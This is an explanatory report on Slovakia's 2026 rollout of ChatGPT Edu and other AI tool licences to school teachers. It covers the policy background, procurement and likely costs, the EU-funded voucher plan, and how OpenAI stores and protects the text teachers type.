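# Slovakia's ChatGPT licences for school teachers

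## What did Slovakia announce in May 2026, and what led up to it?

On 12 May 2026 Slovakia's education minister, Tomáš Drucker, announced at a press conference in Bratislava that primary and secondary school teachers would receive licences for ChatGPT, a program made by the American company OpenAI. The offer covered about 80,000 teachers, and using the program was to be voluntary. It extended a partnership that the ministry and OpenAI had begun in January at teacher-training faculties, and it is part of a wider government plan from 2025 to bring artificial intelligence (AI) into schools. By October the offer had become a choice of four tools, Copilot, ChatGPT, Mistral and Gemini, according to Teraz.sk's *Rezort školstva pripomína riaditeľom aktiváciu účtu pre AI nástroje* (2026).

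Drucker heads the Ministry of Education, Research, Development and Youth and belongs to Hlas-SD, a social democratic party in the governing coalition.

ChatGPT is the best-known example of generative AI, which is software that produces text, images or other material in answer to a written request. A teacher might ask it for ten questions on the water cycle, then for an easier set, then for an answer key to both. Its answers read smoothly even when they are wrong, so the teacher has to know the subject well enough to catch mistakes.

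Anyone can open a free ChatGPT account under OpenAI's consumer terms. ChatGPT Edu is a separate product that OpenAI sells to educational institutions, which manage the accounts centrally and have different data terms. When the Slovak Ministry of Education presented its first purchase of ChatGPT Edu, it described a version designed for universities, with access to OpenAI's latest models. It added that OpenAI does not use student and teacher data to train its models. In announcing a similar scheme in Greece, OpenAI listed business-grade security and controls, and support for compliance with the GDPR, the European Union's general data protection law. According to these descriptions, which come from the buyer and the seller, the main advantage over thousands of free accounts is that a school system has control over who has access and what happens to the text they type.

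### The terms of 12 May

*Drucker*, a report of the press conference by the Slovak news agency TASR, gives the terms. Teachers can use ChatGPT Edu if they wish, for example when preparing lessons, and the state will pay only for the licences they use. OpenAI has promised not to train its model on data from Slovak schools, though how far that promise extends depends on the contract. The ministry also intends to give OpenAI feedback and to work with it on research into how AI tools affect educational outcomes. Two universities are to carry out that research: Bratislava's Slovak University of Technology, known as STU, and Košice's Technical University, known as TUKE.

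The licences are for teachers. Nothing in the May terms gives pupils an account.

If the state pays only for licences that are used, 80,000 is the maximum, and OpenAI bears the risk that some go unused. If one teacher in four takes up the offer, the state would pay for about 20,000. In January, by contrast, the ministry bought a fixed number of licences for the teacher-training faculties, whether or not they were used. Paying by use is sensible for a voluntary scheme, since nobody could know in May how many teachers would want a licence. But the minister's phrase leaves unclear whether the state would pay for a teacher who activates an account in September, tries it twice and never returns.

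Pascoe reported the same terms in *Primary and Secondary School Teachers to Receive ChatGPT Licences*, on the website of the public broadcaster, STVR. Pascoe credits TASR, so the two reports amount to one account of the event.

### An announcement, or a negotiation?

The Slovak Ministry of Education published its own page on the subject around the same time, and its wording is more cautious than the minister's.

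| | TASR, reporting the minister | Slovak Ministry of Education, on its own page |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Teachers "will receive" licences | The ministry is "in discussions" with OpenAI and other partners |
| Tool | ChatGPT Edu | "Safe and high-quality AI tools", with no product named for schools |
| Reach | About 80,000 primary and secondary teachers | All teachers in Slovakia, gradually |
| Date | None | By the end of the year |
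| Research | Effect of AI tools on educational outcomes | Effect of AI tools on university students' academic outcomes |

On its page, the ministry describes a "possibility" of expanding the cooperation into regional education, the Slovak term for schooling below university level. It would be unlikely to use that word if it had already signed a contract for 80,000 licences. Drucker most likely announced a political decision and its main conditions while officials were still working out with whom and on what terms to carry it out. The phrase "and other partners" also mattered, since the ministry later offered tools from four companies.

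OpenAI's publicity also fits this reading, but it is weaker evidence. On 20 May, eight days after the press conference, OpenAI (2026) published an update on its work with national governments. Its entry on Slovakia mentions an early survey of university educators and a ministry team that used OpenAI's software to draft revised professional standards for teachers. It does not mention licences for 80,000 school teachers, which would have been one of the larger deployments on the page. But the entry is one short item in a list of results so far, and OpenAI may have left out the licences because the scheme had not started and had no results yet.

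By mid-May 2026, the minister had publicly committed to voluntary use, payment based on use and keeping school data out of model training. The pilot at the teacher-training faculties was running, and STU and TUKE were to carry out their research with OpenAI's support. The contract for schools, the supplier and the starting date were still undecided. The ministry described covering every teacher by the end of the year as an "ambition".

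The ministry's page describes the research in the last row of the table as a study of university students, although the TASR report gives the impression that it would measure how the new licences affected school pupils. The study may be well worth doing, but a finding about engineering students in Košice is weak evidence about ten-year-olds whose teacher drafts worksheets with ChatGPT.

### The plan of 2025

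The licences grew out of the Slovak Ministry of Education's *Plán zodpovedného využívania AI vo vzdelávaní na Slovensku 2025*, a plan for the responsible use of AI in education that runs to 2027. Eurydice, the European Union's information network on education systems, dates the plan's launch to September 2025. The plan starts from the premise that AI is already part of children's daily lives and that shielding them from it is not enough, so schools have to teach pupils how the technology works, where it fails and how to use it safely.

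The plan has five strands. One brings teaching about AI into primary and secondary schools and builds up expertise at universities. Another, "AI for all", aims to give every pupil, student and teacher equal access to good AI tools. A third aims to use AI to cut teachers' administrative work and adapt lessons to individual pupils. The remaining two deal with managing the school system and with research and development. The ChatGPT offer serves the aims of widening access and cutting workload. It has much less to do with teaching about AI, because a teacher can use a licence every day to write tests without ever teaching a class about AI.

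Four principles run through the plan, and they make a useful yardstick for what came later:

- Accessibility: every pupil and student has a right to education about, and with, the technologies that affect their lives.
- Equality: AI must not deepen existing differences in digital skills and should help to reduce them.
- Quality: the school system will prefer proven, effective tools of real teaching value, and will support schools and teachers in adopting them.
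- Safety: schools must use AI tools in a secure environment that respects people's rights, protects the data of pupils, students and staff, and supports their autonomy.

The May terms do reasonably well on two of these. Offering a licence to any teacher who wants one means that access no longer depends on whether a school can pay for AI tools, and the promise on model training goes some way towards the principle of safety. Quality is harder to judge. The plan asks for proven tools, and the ministry justified the move into schools by citing the success of the pilot at the teacher-training faculties, which was about four months old by mid-May. According to the ministry, the pilot had shown that systematic work with AI can significantly strengthen the digital skills of future teachers. Even if that is right, the result concerns the skills of adult students and leaves open whether lessons get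 better.

In its text on the "AI for all" strand, the Slovak Ministry of Education (2025) warned that existing gaps could grow if AI tools reached only the more active or better-equipped pupils. The same reasoning applies to teachers. When use is voluntary, the confident ones will probably sign up first, and there is no reason to expect them to be spread evenly across the country's schools. A free licence alone does not close the gap the plan describes, though compulsory use would be a poor remedy and nobody in the ministry proposed it.

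Drucker presented the plan at UNESCO's Digital Learning Week in Paris in September 2025. Green's *Slovakia Launches National Plan for Responsible Use of AI in Schools* reported that Drucker said 70% of Slovak pupils already used AI for school tasks, while only a quarter of teachers used it in their lessons. Much of the later argument rests on these two figures. The comparison is a little unfair, because the pupils' figure counts any use for schoolwork, including homework, while the teachers' figure counts only use in lessons. A teacher who prepared every class with ChatGPT but never showed it to pupils would not be counted. The true gap in experience may therefore be narrower than the gap between the two figures.

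### A series of technology partners

The education ministry had partnered with other technology companies before it announced the ChatGPT licences. In 2025 it signed a memorandum of understanding with Microsoft's Slovak branch. STVR's *Education Ministry partners with Microsoft to boost AI in schools* described a plan to make tools such as Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, widely available to teachers for lesson planning, administration and teaching materials, and to adapt AI tools and lessons to Slovak. Drucker said then that AI should support teachers, not replace them, and he said much the same about ChatGPT a year later. The ministry also began working with NVIDIA, the American chipmaker, in 2025. On 6 May 2026, six days before the ChatGPT press conference, it posted news of an agreement with Google.

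The May announcement looks less like an exclusive choice of OpenAI given that the ministry had been adding partners for about a year. The 2025 plan also allowed for several routes to AI tools, including support for adapting tools to Slovak, a database of suitable products, and an "AI voucher" for schools.

The ministry's first large purchase of ChatGPT licences, however, was from OpenAI. On 15 January 2026 Drucker announced the purchase of 20,000 ChatGPT Edu licences for future teachers and their lecturers for around €1.57 million, according to TASR's *Education Ministry Buys 20,000 ChatGPT-Edu Licences For Teachers*. He called it a strategic partnership and the start of a long cooperation. The licences are free for the students and lecturers.

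According to the ministry, the agreement provides faculties with learning materials and training from the OpenAI Academy, the company's education programme, as well as accounts. It also allows the two sides to develop and test AI tools for the school system and study the effects of AI on teaching. Other faculties can buy licences on the same conditions as the ministry. Drucker presented the agreement as a test of how AI could support the preparation of future teachers. The ministry also meant it to contribute to a national framework of digital and AI competencies, presented in March 2026, which describes what teachers should know and be able to do.

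The ministry was already considering the move into schools in January. Polakovičová reported in *Slovakia Invests in AI Education for Future Teachers* that the licences ran for one year, and that the ministry planned to keep funding them and gradually extend access to other universities and later to regional schools. The May announcement sped up that plan. It extended licences to the entire profession only four months after the first trainee teachers received theirs, before the pilot year was half over and before most of the students in it had taught a class of their own.

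### Education for Countries

On 21 January 2026, six days after Slovakia's purchase, OpenAI (2026) launched Education for Countries, a programme of partnerships with governments and groups of universities on AI in education. Slovakia's deal became part of the programme, and the country was in the first group with Estonia, Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Trinidad and Tobago, the United Arab Emirates and the conference of Italian university rectors.

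The programme offers members AI tools (including ChatGPT Edu), joint research on how AI affects learning and teachers' productivity, training and certificates, and a network in which governments exchange experience. OpenAI says the reason for the programme is a "capability overhang", its term for the gap between what AI tools can do and what people do with them. It sees schools and universities as one of the main ways to close that gap.

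Estonia was the model for this. In February 2025, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Estonian government to give all students and teachers in secondary schools access to ChatGPT Edu, starting with the 10th and 11th grades by that September (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI called it the first initiative to bring the product into a national education system. It generally recommends a slower approach, in which teachers get tools and training first and school pupils get access later, through small pilots that OpenAI develops with local leaders. Slovakia has followed that order so far, starting with trainee teachers and then moving on to working ones.

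Besides its educational aims, OpenAI has a commercial interest in reducing the overhang, because it sells the tools that people are not yet using enough. A ministry of education is concerned with whether more use would help pupils, which may be true of only some uses. The programme's research is supposed to find out. The ministry can also change course, because it is to update Slovakia's plan for 2025–2027 every year in light of new findings about how AI affects learning.

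When Slovakia became a member, its Ministry of Education wrote that the country now ranked among the global leaders in adopting AI in education. This was a large claim, because Slovakia's first ChatGPT Edu licences were only days or weeks old. Drucker was more measured, describing ChatGPT Edu in the faculties as a step towards AI literacy and confidence among teachers.

### The minister's case

Drucker began the May press conference by saying that AI is already part of society and that children often have more experience with it than their parents or teachers. He cited research from the previous year in which eight to nine out of ten young people used generative AI tools. (The 70% he had quoted in Paris was for schoolwork alone, so both figures can be right.) Pupils will go on using these tools whatever the ministry does. He worries that careless use weakens critical thinking, creativity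 and problem-solving, and he wants pupils to use AI in ways that leave those skills intact.

For that, they need adults who know the tools. Drucker had made this point most sharply in March, at a meeting in the United States of countries that work with OpenAI. According to the Slovak Ministry of Education, he said, "If we fail to prepare teachers, AI could widen the gap between schools."

He also argues that AI should relieve teachers of routine tasks and give them more time to work with pupils and build relationships with them. In May he said that AI cannot replace "the human dimension in education" and that teachers should regard it as a helper, not an enemy.

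Jayna Devani, who leads OpenAI's international work on education, supported him with company figures. TASR reports that ChatGPT has some 950 million weekly users, and Devani said that a fifth of conversations concerned teaching and learning. She added that such use must be responsible if it is to promote critical thinking and creativity. The figures are evidence that people all over the world ask ChatGPT about learning, but not that they learn more as a result or that Slovak teachers need this product.

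The first half of Drucker's case describes the problem well. Few people who spend time with teenagers would dispute that they use AI, and a teacher who has never tried ChatGPT will struggle to explain to a class why its answer about the Slovak National Uprising is wrong. The argument that teachers therefore need a licence is weaker. A licence lets teachers gain experience, but it is mainly a tool for their own preparation, and they could become very quick at producing worksheets without learning how to set an essay that pupils cannot hand over to a machine. The minister's own remark in March was about preparing teachers, which takes training as well as software. And if teachers lacked only familiarity, many could get a fair amount of it from a free account, although without the data protection the ministry wants.

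The time-saving argument depends on two claims that nobody had established for Slovak schools in May. AI would have to save teachers time even after they had checked and corrected its output, and they would have to spend that time on pupils rather than on other paperwork or finishing work earlier. Finishing earlier would help tired teachers, but it was not what the minister promised. The survey of university educators that OpenAI mentioned on 20 May is encouraging on the first claim, but lecturers do different work from primary school teachers, and the survey recorded the lecturers' own estimates.

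### First reactions

The TASR and STVR reports include no comment from a teachers' union, the Slovak Chamber of Teachers (a professional association) or an opposition party, and no statement by any of them from later in May has surfaced. Both reports cover only the press conference, so the lack of criticism doesn't imply approval. There may also have been little to oppose yet, because no teacher had to do anything, the state owed nothing until someone used a licence, and the ministry was still in discussions.

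*Generative AI in the School Environment* (Bajúzová and Mančík, 2026) provides some evidence of what school staff thought they needed at about that time. It analyses an anonymous online questionnaire completed by 150 employees of Slovak schools. Pupils commonly used AI in these schools, but formal rules for it were uneven. The paper recommends clear school rules and practical professional development, neither of which a ChatGPT licence supplies by itself. It was submitted on 18 May, six days after the press conference, so the answers are very unlikely to reflect experience with the new licences. Because the survey was small and exploratory, its results cannot be generalised to 80,000 teachers.

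In July, the daily Hospodárske noviny reported on a related reform that would make AI a compulsory part of teaching, first at gymnáziá, the academic secondary schools, and later at other secondary schools (Kohár, 2026, *Študentov čaká nová realita, AI bude povinnou súčasťou vyučovania*). The article's headline included a head teacher's view that nobody knows how it will turn out. The head teacher was commenting on compulsory teaching about AI, not on voluntary licences for staff.

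The Council of the EU, in which the member states' education ministers meet, approved conclusions on teachers in the age of AI on 11 May 2026, the day before Drucker's press conference with OpenAI. The text, *Závery Rady o učiteľoch v ére umelej inteligencie (AI)* (2026), calls it crucial to reduce dependence on AI tools and technologies developed outside Europe, and expressly includes education and training. OpenAI is American, as are Microsoft, NVIDIA and Google, the ministry's other partners up to then. Council conclusions do not bind a national ministry's purchases, and by October the Slovak offer included one European tool, from the French company Mistral.

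## What have teachers received since, and what does it cost?

By 19 November 2026, Slovak teachers had received the first of the four AI tools in the ministry's offer, almost certainly Microsoft's Copilot. Teachers who had ordered ChatGPT were still waiting, six months after Drucker promised it. The best guide to the cost is the ministry's January purchase for the teacher-training faculties, at about €78.50 per licence. At that price, a year of ChatGPT for all 80,000 teachers would cost about €6.28 million.

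### From talks to the first tool

On 26 September, Teraz.sk's *Rezort školstva rozvíja spoluprácu s OpenAI v oblasti vzdelávania* (2026) reported that the ministry was developing its cooperation with OpenAI and that both were interested in making AI practically useful to schools, teachers and pupils. This description could apply to almost any stage of a negotiation.

A week later, on 3 October, Teraz.sk reported that the ministry had reminded head teachers to activate an account for AI tools. Presumably, heads had already heard about the account and some had not yet activated it.

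By 20 October schools could place orders. Noviny.sk's *ChatGPT, Gemini či Copilot zadarmo* (2026) described the products as the paid versions of ChatGPT, Mistral, Copilot and Gemini, which schools get free. The offer had also widened to include specialist staff, a category that includes school psychologists and speech therapists.

Schools had already ordered almost 150,000 AI licences by 30 October, according to Teraz.sk's *Školy si objednali už takmer 150.000 AI licencií* (2026). On 19 November, Teraz.sk's *Učiteľom sa sprístupňuje prvý zo štyroch bezplatných nástrojov AI* (2026) reported that the first of the four tools was becoming available. The site filed this report under the keyword "Copilot" and none of the other three tools' names, which is indirect but fairly strong evidence that the first tool was Copilot.

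Copilot was also the easiest tool to start with. In its 2025 plan, the Slovak Ministry of Education noted that all pupils, students and teachers had already received licences for Office 365 A3, a Microsoft software package for schools. Adding a product to existing accounts should take less work than setting up tens of thousands of new ones with another company. This would explain why the tool Drucker announced in May did not come first, though it is a guess about the ministry's reasons. It is uncertain whether ChatGPT, Mistral or Gemini reached schools in the two weeks after 19 November.

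The ministry still had to meet its end-of-year deadline, which also appears in the Slovak Ministry of Education's *Ministerstvo školstva podpísalo memorandum o spolupráci so spoločnosťou Google*. The ministry could claim to have met it with Copilot alone, provided that every teacher who wants a licence can get one, because the aim is not tied to one product. Copilot does not fulfil Drucker's statement in May, which was more specific.

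### How a licence reaches a teacher

The autumn reports outline the procedure:

1. The head teacher activates the school's account for AI tools.
2. The school orders licences for its teachers and specialist staff in the application of DigiEDU, the ministry's programme for digital equipment and services in schools.
3. The ministry releases the tools one at a time, so a school that ordered several of them receives them on different dates.
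4. A teacher who ordered a licence and did not get it turns to the school's IT administrator, as the ministry advised in November.

The last step suggests that schools assign the licences themselves, and that some licences got stuck there.

In May, Drucker had spoken of an offer that teachers could accept or decline. Under the October procedure, the head teacher and the IT administrator both have to act before a teacher can get a licence, so a teacher who wants one goes without if the head ignores the reminder. This is unlikely to be a problem for long in a large secondary school. A village school with six teachers may have nobody whose main job is IT, and its teachers could remain without licences.

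In *Zámer a podklady národného projektu pre Program Slovensko 2021-2027*, its 2026 proposal for an EU-funded project on AI in schools, the Slovak Ministry of Education saw a medium risk that some schools would lack the equipment or staff to take part and that others might not want to. It proposed technical and methodological support to address this.

### Why there are more orders than teachers

The 150,000 orders come to nearly two for each of the roughly 80,000 teachers in the scheme, most likely because one person can order more than one of the four tools. Specialist staff add some orders, but probably far too few to account for the other 70,000. Schools may also have ordered extra, because an order costs them nothing and a head teacher could not know in October which tool each colleague would prefer.

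The total is therefore a weaker measure of demand than it seems. Assuming nobody ordered the same tool twice, the orders represent at least 37,500 people, the number if each wanted all four tools. They could also represent the entire profession, with most teachers choosing two. Because the total combines all four tools, it doesn't show how many teachers want ChatGPT. In principle, all 150,000 orders could be for Copilot and Gemini.

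That is still a high number for a voluntary scheme that had only recently opened for orders, and heads and teachers were clearly interested. It is not yet known how many of them will be using the tools in March, which will affect both the scheme's cost and its value.

### What the January purchase suggests about the price

The ministry paid around €1.57 million for the 20,000 ChatGPT Edu licences it bought in January, or €78.50 each. But Drucker said at the time, according to TASR, that the ministry had secured a significant discount and that a licence cost €4.76 per month. That comes to €57.12 per licence over twelve months, or €1.14 million for all 20,000, which is about €430,000 less than the reported total.

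Value added tax may explain part of the difference. Slovakia's standard rate is 23%, so if the monthly price excludes tax and the total includes it, a licence would cost about €70.26 a year and the whole purchase about €1.41 million. That leaves about €165,000 unexplained. The purchase may have included other services, or the licences may run for longer than twelve months, although Polakovičová reported a one-year term. The €78.50 is the safer rough estimate of the state's cost per licence, because it comes from the total.

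Drucker's claim of a discount is believable. The University of Georgia, in the US, lists one ChatGPT Edu licence at $276 per year in its *AI Licensing Purchasing Program*, roughly three times the Slovak price at recent exchange rates. Some gap is expected, because departments there buy licences one at a time, while Slovakia bought 20,000 at once.

The table applies both January prices to the school scheme. The amounts are illustrations, and the contract price for schools may be different.

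| Teachers who use ChatGPT for a year | At €57.12 per licence | At €78.50 per licence |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (one in four) | €1.14 million | €1.57 million |
| 40,000 (half) | €2.28 million | €3.14 million |
| 80,000 (all) | €4.57 million | €6.28 million |

The price could be lower or higher. A larger customer can usually negotiate a lower price, but a seller that earns nothing from unused licences has reason to charge more for those in use.

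The table also leaves out the three other tools. If teachers used all of the nearly 150,000 licences that schools had ordered by the end of October, and each cost €78.50, the bill would be close to €11.8 million a year. This is only a rough guide to scale, because Copilot, Gemini and Mistral have their own prices, but it shows that giving each teacher several tools could cost more than choosing any one supplier.

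The state may also be paying for some features that schools already have. At the University of Georgia, all staff and students can use a version of Copilot through their ordinary Microsoft 365 accounts, without a premium licence. If the Slovak A3 accounts include something similar, a paid Copilot licence adds only the features that version lacks, and a teacher who wants help with a worksheet might not notice the difference.

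### What payment by use changes

The ministry pays only for licences in use. At €78.50 each, licences for 20,000 teachers would cost €1.57 million. If the ministry had instead bought 80,000 licences outright at that price and a quarter of the teachers had used them, it would have spent €6.28 million, or €314 for each teacher who used one.

Low use is a realistic worry. Charles University's *Vyjádření k ChatGPT EDU* (2025) explained why the Prague university was wary of buying expensive subscriptions in bulk. Palacký University in Olomouc had bought subscriptions to DeepL, a translation program, and a large share of the users rarely or never used them, while people who had not received one were very dissatisfied. Offering everyone a licence and charging only for the active ones avoids both problems, at least in theory. DeepL is a narrower tool than ChatGPT, so the share of idle licences may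 differ.

Under this arrangement, the ministry gives up a predictable bill. It has to be able to pay for 80,000 users even if it expects 30,000, and the cost rises if it succeeds in encouraging more teachers to use ChatGPT. The supplier earns more when more teachers log in, which is a good incentive as long as logging in goes together with better or quicker work.

The cost depends heavily on what counts as use, which Drucker did not define in the terms that TASR reported. Suppose that 60,000 teachers activate ChatGPT during the year but only 20,000 open it in a typical month. If the state owes a yearly fee of €78.50 for each teacher who activates it, the bill is €4.71 million. If it owes a twelfth of that fee for each teacher who is active in a given month, the bill is €1.57 million, a third as much for the same use. Charging by activation would also bring back much of the waste that payment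 by use is supposed to prevent, because the state would owe the full fee even for teachers who tried ChatGPT once out of curiosity.

It is also unclear whether the promise covers all four products on offer. Drucker made it about OpenAI's product, before the ministry had presented the choice of four. Microsoft, Google and Mistral may have agreed to the same condition, or they may charge for every licence a school orders. If they charge for every licence, the schools' generous orders in October would be expensive.

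### The contracts and the source of the money

The contracts would answer most of these questions. Slovak ministries have to publish their contracts in a central public register, where entries normally list the supplier, price and duration. The supplier may be a reseller rather than the company that makes the tool, since public bodies often buy software that way.

TED's *Digitálne vybavenie škôl* (2026), a notice in the European Union's online journal of public tenders, describes one possible route for such a purchase. It concerns a dynamic purchasing system that the ministry runs for school IT, including software packages, tablets and laptops. Suppliers that meet the conditions can join such a system at any time, and the buyer invites them to compete for each order. AI licences could fit under software packages. But the notice is unlikely to record the purchase of these licences, because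 it dates from 5 May, a week before the press conference, when the ministry was still discussing the school offer.

Schools order the licences through DigiEDU, a programme in Slovakia's recovery plan, but this does not show that DigiEDU pays for them. In its project proposal, the Slovak Ministry of Education described DigiEDU as an investment of about €190 million, excluding tax, in fast internet connections and equipment such as projectors, teachers' laptops and pupils' tablets. The money for the licences could come from DigiEDU, which has previously supplied Office 365 licences, or from the ministry's ordinary budget.

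Renewing the faculties' one-year licences will also cost money. They expire in early 2027 if the term began with the purchase, and by then the ministry may be paying for both trainee and working teachers.

### The national project and its AI vouchers

The ministry's proposal for the EU-funded national project on AI in schools below university level includes funds for licences, so at first it looks like the missing source of money. The budget is €3,695,053 over 24 months. The European Social Fund Plus would pay 85% and the Slovak state budget 15%, or about €554,000.

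More than half of the total, €2 million, would go on AI vouchers, one-off grants for schools to buy AI licences. Salaries for experts and other staff would take another €1.1 million. Slovakia's fee for an international study of pupils' digital skills in 2028 accounts for €346,500, and the remaining €242,000 is a flat rate for other costs.

The ministry calculated the €2 million by multiplying an average grant of €2,000 by 1,000 schools. At the January price of €78.50, an average voucher would buy 25 ChatGPT Edu licences for a year. Schools with more pupils would get larger vouchers.

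Schools would have to compete for the vouchers because the ministry expected more interest than it could fund. It planned to score applications and favour schools with many pupils who are poor, disabled or from marginalised Roma communities, as well as schools that had missed out in earlier rounds. Special schools could apply too. Each winning school would have to provide something in return, such as a staff training session, an open workshop or a set of worksheets, and document it in a final report.

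The vouchers could pay only for licences designed for education. Consumer tools with no separate education version would be ineligible, as would general school administration systems. The proposal contradicts itself on hardware. Its description of the vouchers rules out spending on devices or networks, but its list of risks mentions using vouchers for infrastructure to help poorly equipped schools.

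This project does not appear to pay for the October offer. The clearest evidence is the ministry's statement that the project is not meant to introduce blanket funding of commercial AI tools for all teachers and specialist staff. Its €2 million over two years would cover only about 25,000 licences for one year at the January price, and it aims to support 1,000 staff, or one for every 80 teachers in the May announcement. The procedure also differs, because any school can order through DigiEDU, while the project's vouchers are awarded by competition. The proposal mentions central purchasing of licences as an advantage of a national project, but its budget has no line for it.

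It is less certain whether the project won approval. That decision is made by a commission that oversees this part of Slovakia's EU funding. Komisia CP4's *Zápisnica z 22. zasadnutia Komisie pri Monitorovacom výbore pre Program Slovensko* (2026), the minutes of its meeting in Bratislava on 19 March 2026, lists resolutions numbered 1 to 8. The date would fit a decision on the project, since the ministry had held a round table on it on 24 February and planned to open the formal call in May, but it doesn't prove that the commission voted in favour. The vouchers remain only planned until a resolution or a signed grant shows otherwise.

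If the grants do go ahead, a school that spends its voucher on ChatGPT Edu would be buying something the ministry already provides free under the October offer. The grants would make more sense for specialised tools, such as software that helps pupils with disabilities. The ministry had such software in mind when it made special schools eligible.

In the proposal, the ministry described the vouchers as a time-limited way for schools to test selected tools and learn about their benefits and costs. It would decide whether and how to fund AI tools more widely only after an evaluation. By October, however, it was offering paid versions of four tools to teachers in every primary and secondary school. A 24-month project whose call was due to open in May could not have produced that evaluation by then.

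## What happens to the information teachers type into ChatGPT?

Drucker promised in May that OpenAI would not train its model on data from Slovak schools, TASR reported. But OpenAI still stores what teachers type. Some of its staff and the school's administrators may be able to read it, and a court can order the company to keep it. Under the GDPR, the school also remains responsible for what its teachers enter about pupils. This matters much more for a list of pupils' names, marks and diagnoses than for a worksheet on the water cycle.

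### What the promise covers

The model behind ChatGPT computes its answers from billions of numerical settings, which training adjusts using example text. According to *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), OpenAI improves ChatGPT by training it further on people's conversations unless they opt out. This text can influence the answers that strangers get, and a model occasionally reproduces a piece of it word for word. Removing one pupil's details from a trained model is very hard.

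If OpenAI does not train a model on a conversation, the conversation does not change the model's internal settings. It remains only as a stored record, which someone can find and delete.

The promise matches OpenAI's usual terms. Under the July 2026 version, OpenAI does not use ChatGPT Edu data to train models unless the customer has explicitly opted in, as quoted in *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy*, a page on ConductAtlas, which archives companies' legal terms. The Slovak Ministry of Education described the same protection for the teacher-training faculties. The promise is therefore believable, but Slovakia got no special concession unless its contract also rules out opting in later.

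OpenAI can still use the text for some purposes besides answering the teacher. The terms that ConductAtlas quotes let the company run customers' data through automated classifiers and safety tools, partly to understand how people use its services. A classifier might label a chat as lesson planning. This is far less intrusive than model training, but teachers who heard only the minister's promise might not expect it.

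Drucker's promise covered only OpenAI. Teachers who choose Copilot, Gemini or Mistral depend on those companies' terms. RVP.cz's *FAQ AI a právo ve škole* (2025), legal guidance for Czech schools, lists the education versions of Copilot and Gemini among tools that do not use people's data to train models further.

The contract for Slovak schools has not been found, so OpenAI's standard terms are the best available guide. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), in force since January 2026, is its general data contract for organisations and includes clauses for European customers. But ConductAtlas quotes OpenAI as saying that it handles ChatGPT Edu data under a separate Student Data Privacy Agreement. In one such agreement with an American customer, OpenAI (2025) agreed not to use student data for targeted advertising and to dispose of the data when the agreement ended. A Slovak contract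 would need the European clauses, so the addendum is the closer model.

### Storage and deletion

Chats stay in a teacher's account until the teacher deletes them or they are deleted under the workspace's retention policy, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. A workspace is the shared area that holds an organisation's accounts. OpenAI schedules deleted chats for permanent removal within 30 days, unless it has already separated them from the person's identity or must keep them for security or legal reasons.

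The administrators of an Edu workspace decide how long it keeps chats. According to OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance* (2025), the default is to keep them indefinitely, and the shortest custom period is 90 days. The guide covers ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large companies, but Edu probably works the same way. With a 90-day limit, a chat from 1 September would expire on 30 November and leave OpenAI's systems by about the end of December. With the default setting, a chat about a pupil could still be stored after the pupil has left school.

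ChatGPT may save an uploaded file separately from the chat, which teachers can easily miss. If it does, deleting the conversation leaves the file in the account's library until the teacher deletes it there or the retention policy removes it. Removing a teacher who changes jobs cuts off their access at once, but the retention policy determines what happens to their chats.

### Who can read the text

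OpenAI limits its employees' access to customers' conversations. The terms that ConductAtlas quotes are most specific about data from software that connects directly to OpenAI's models. Authorised staff and some specialised contractors may view that data for engineering support, investigations of possible abuse and legal compliance. The rules for Edu conversations are probably similar. OpenAI also promises in its addendum that everyone it authorises to handle the data is bound to keep it confidential.

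The employer may also have access, since Edu customers can obtain audit and compliance data from their workspace, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*. It is unclear whose administrators would have this access, because nobody has said publicly whether each Slovak school will have its own workspace or the ministry will run a shared one. Teachers would be wise to treat the account like work email and keep private matters out of it.

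OpenAI also uses subcontractors for ChatGPT Edu. In July 2026, its *Sub-processor list* (2026) named 18, a few of which handle data only if the customer chooses a particular feature. Most of the 18 provide computing, storage or customer support. Microsoft and Google are both listed as cloud providers, so a school that picks ChatGPT over Copilot and Gemini may still have its data on their servers.

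Two of the support companies work partly or wholly in the Philippines. For support work, they see only what a customer chooses to share, which could include a screenshot of a class list attached by an IT administrator. One of them, TaskUs, also helps OpenAI moderate GPTs, which are custom versions of ChatGPT. If a GPT is private to a school's workspace, that review starts only when the customer asks for it, for instance by reporting the GPT. OpenAI tells customers when it adds a subcontractor and gives them 30 days to object. It remains liable for what its subcontractors do, subject to the limits in the main contract.

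### What stays in Europe

ChatGPT Edu does not automatically keep data in Europe, but new customers can choose European storage at no extra cost. Eligible ones can also have the model produce its answers on European machines. OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025) dates this second option to January 2026. The table draws on OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* and assumes the customer has both options.

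| Data or step | Where it happens |
|---|---|
| Saved chats, files and their backups | Europe |
| The model's work on an answer | Europe |
| Extracting text from an uploaded PDF or Word file | Possibly elsewhere |
| Web searches and connected outside apps | Wherever the other company works, on its terms |
| Logins, billing details and the workspace's name | Possibly elsewhere |

"Europe" here means the European Economic Area (the EU with Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) and Switzerland. OpenAI sets the storage region when it creates a workspace, and administrators can see the setting but cannot change it themselves. The ministry therefore needed to settle the region before the accounts existed. Teachers were still waiting for ChatGPT in late November, so the ministry may have had time to do this.

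The GDPR permits transfers outside the EU if the data keep equivalent protection. European customers sign with OpenAI's Irish company. Under the addendum, that company may send data outside Europe only if the European Commission has approved the receiving country's protection or the Commission's standard contract clauses cover the transfer. Some data do leave Europe, but the transfers can be lawful under these rules.

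### The court order of 2025

A lawsuit in the United States shows why storing users' data is a separate matter from training models on it. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over copyright, and on 13 May 2025 the court ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data". OpenAI objected in a filing, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users.

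The order covered free and ordinary paid accounts. OpenAI had to keep even chats that users had deleted, which it would normally have removed within 30 days. The order did not cover ChatGPT Edu and Enterprise, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). The obligation to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, though OpenAI went on storing a limited set of records from the period the order covered.

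The order did not lead OpenAI to change its model training rules. If a Slovak teacher with a free account had opted out of model training, typed something about a pupil in June 2025 and deleted the chat the same evening, OpenAI would not have used the chat to train its models, but it would still have stored it.

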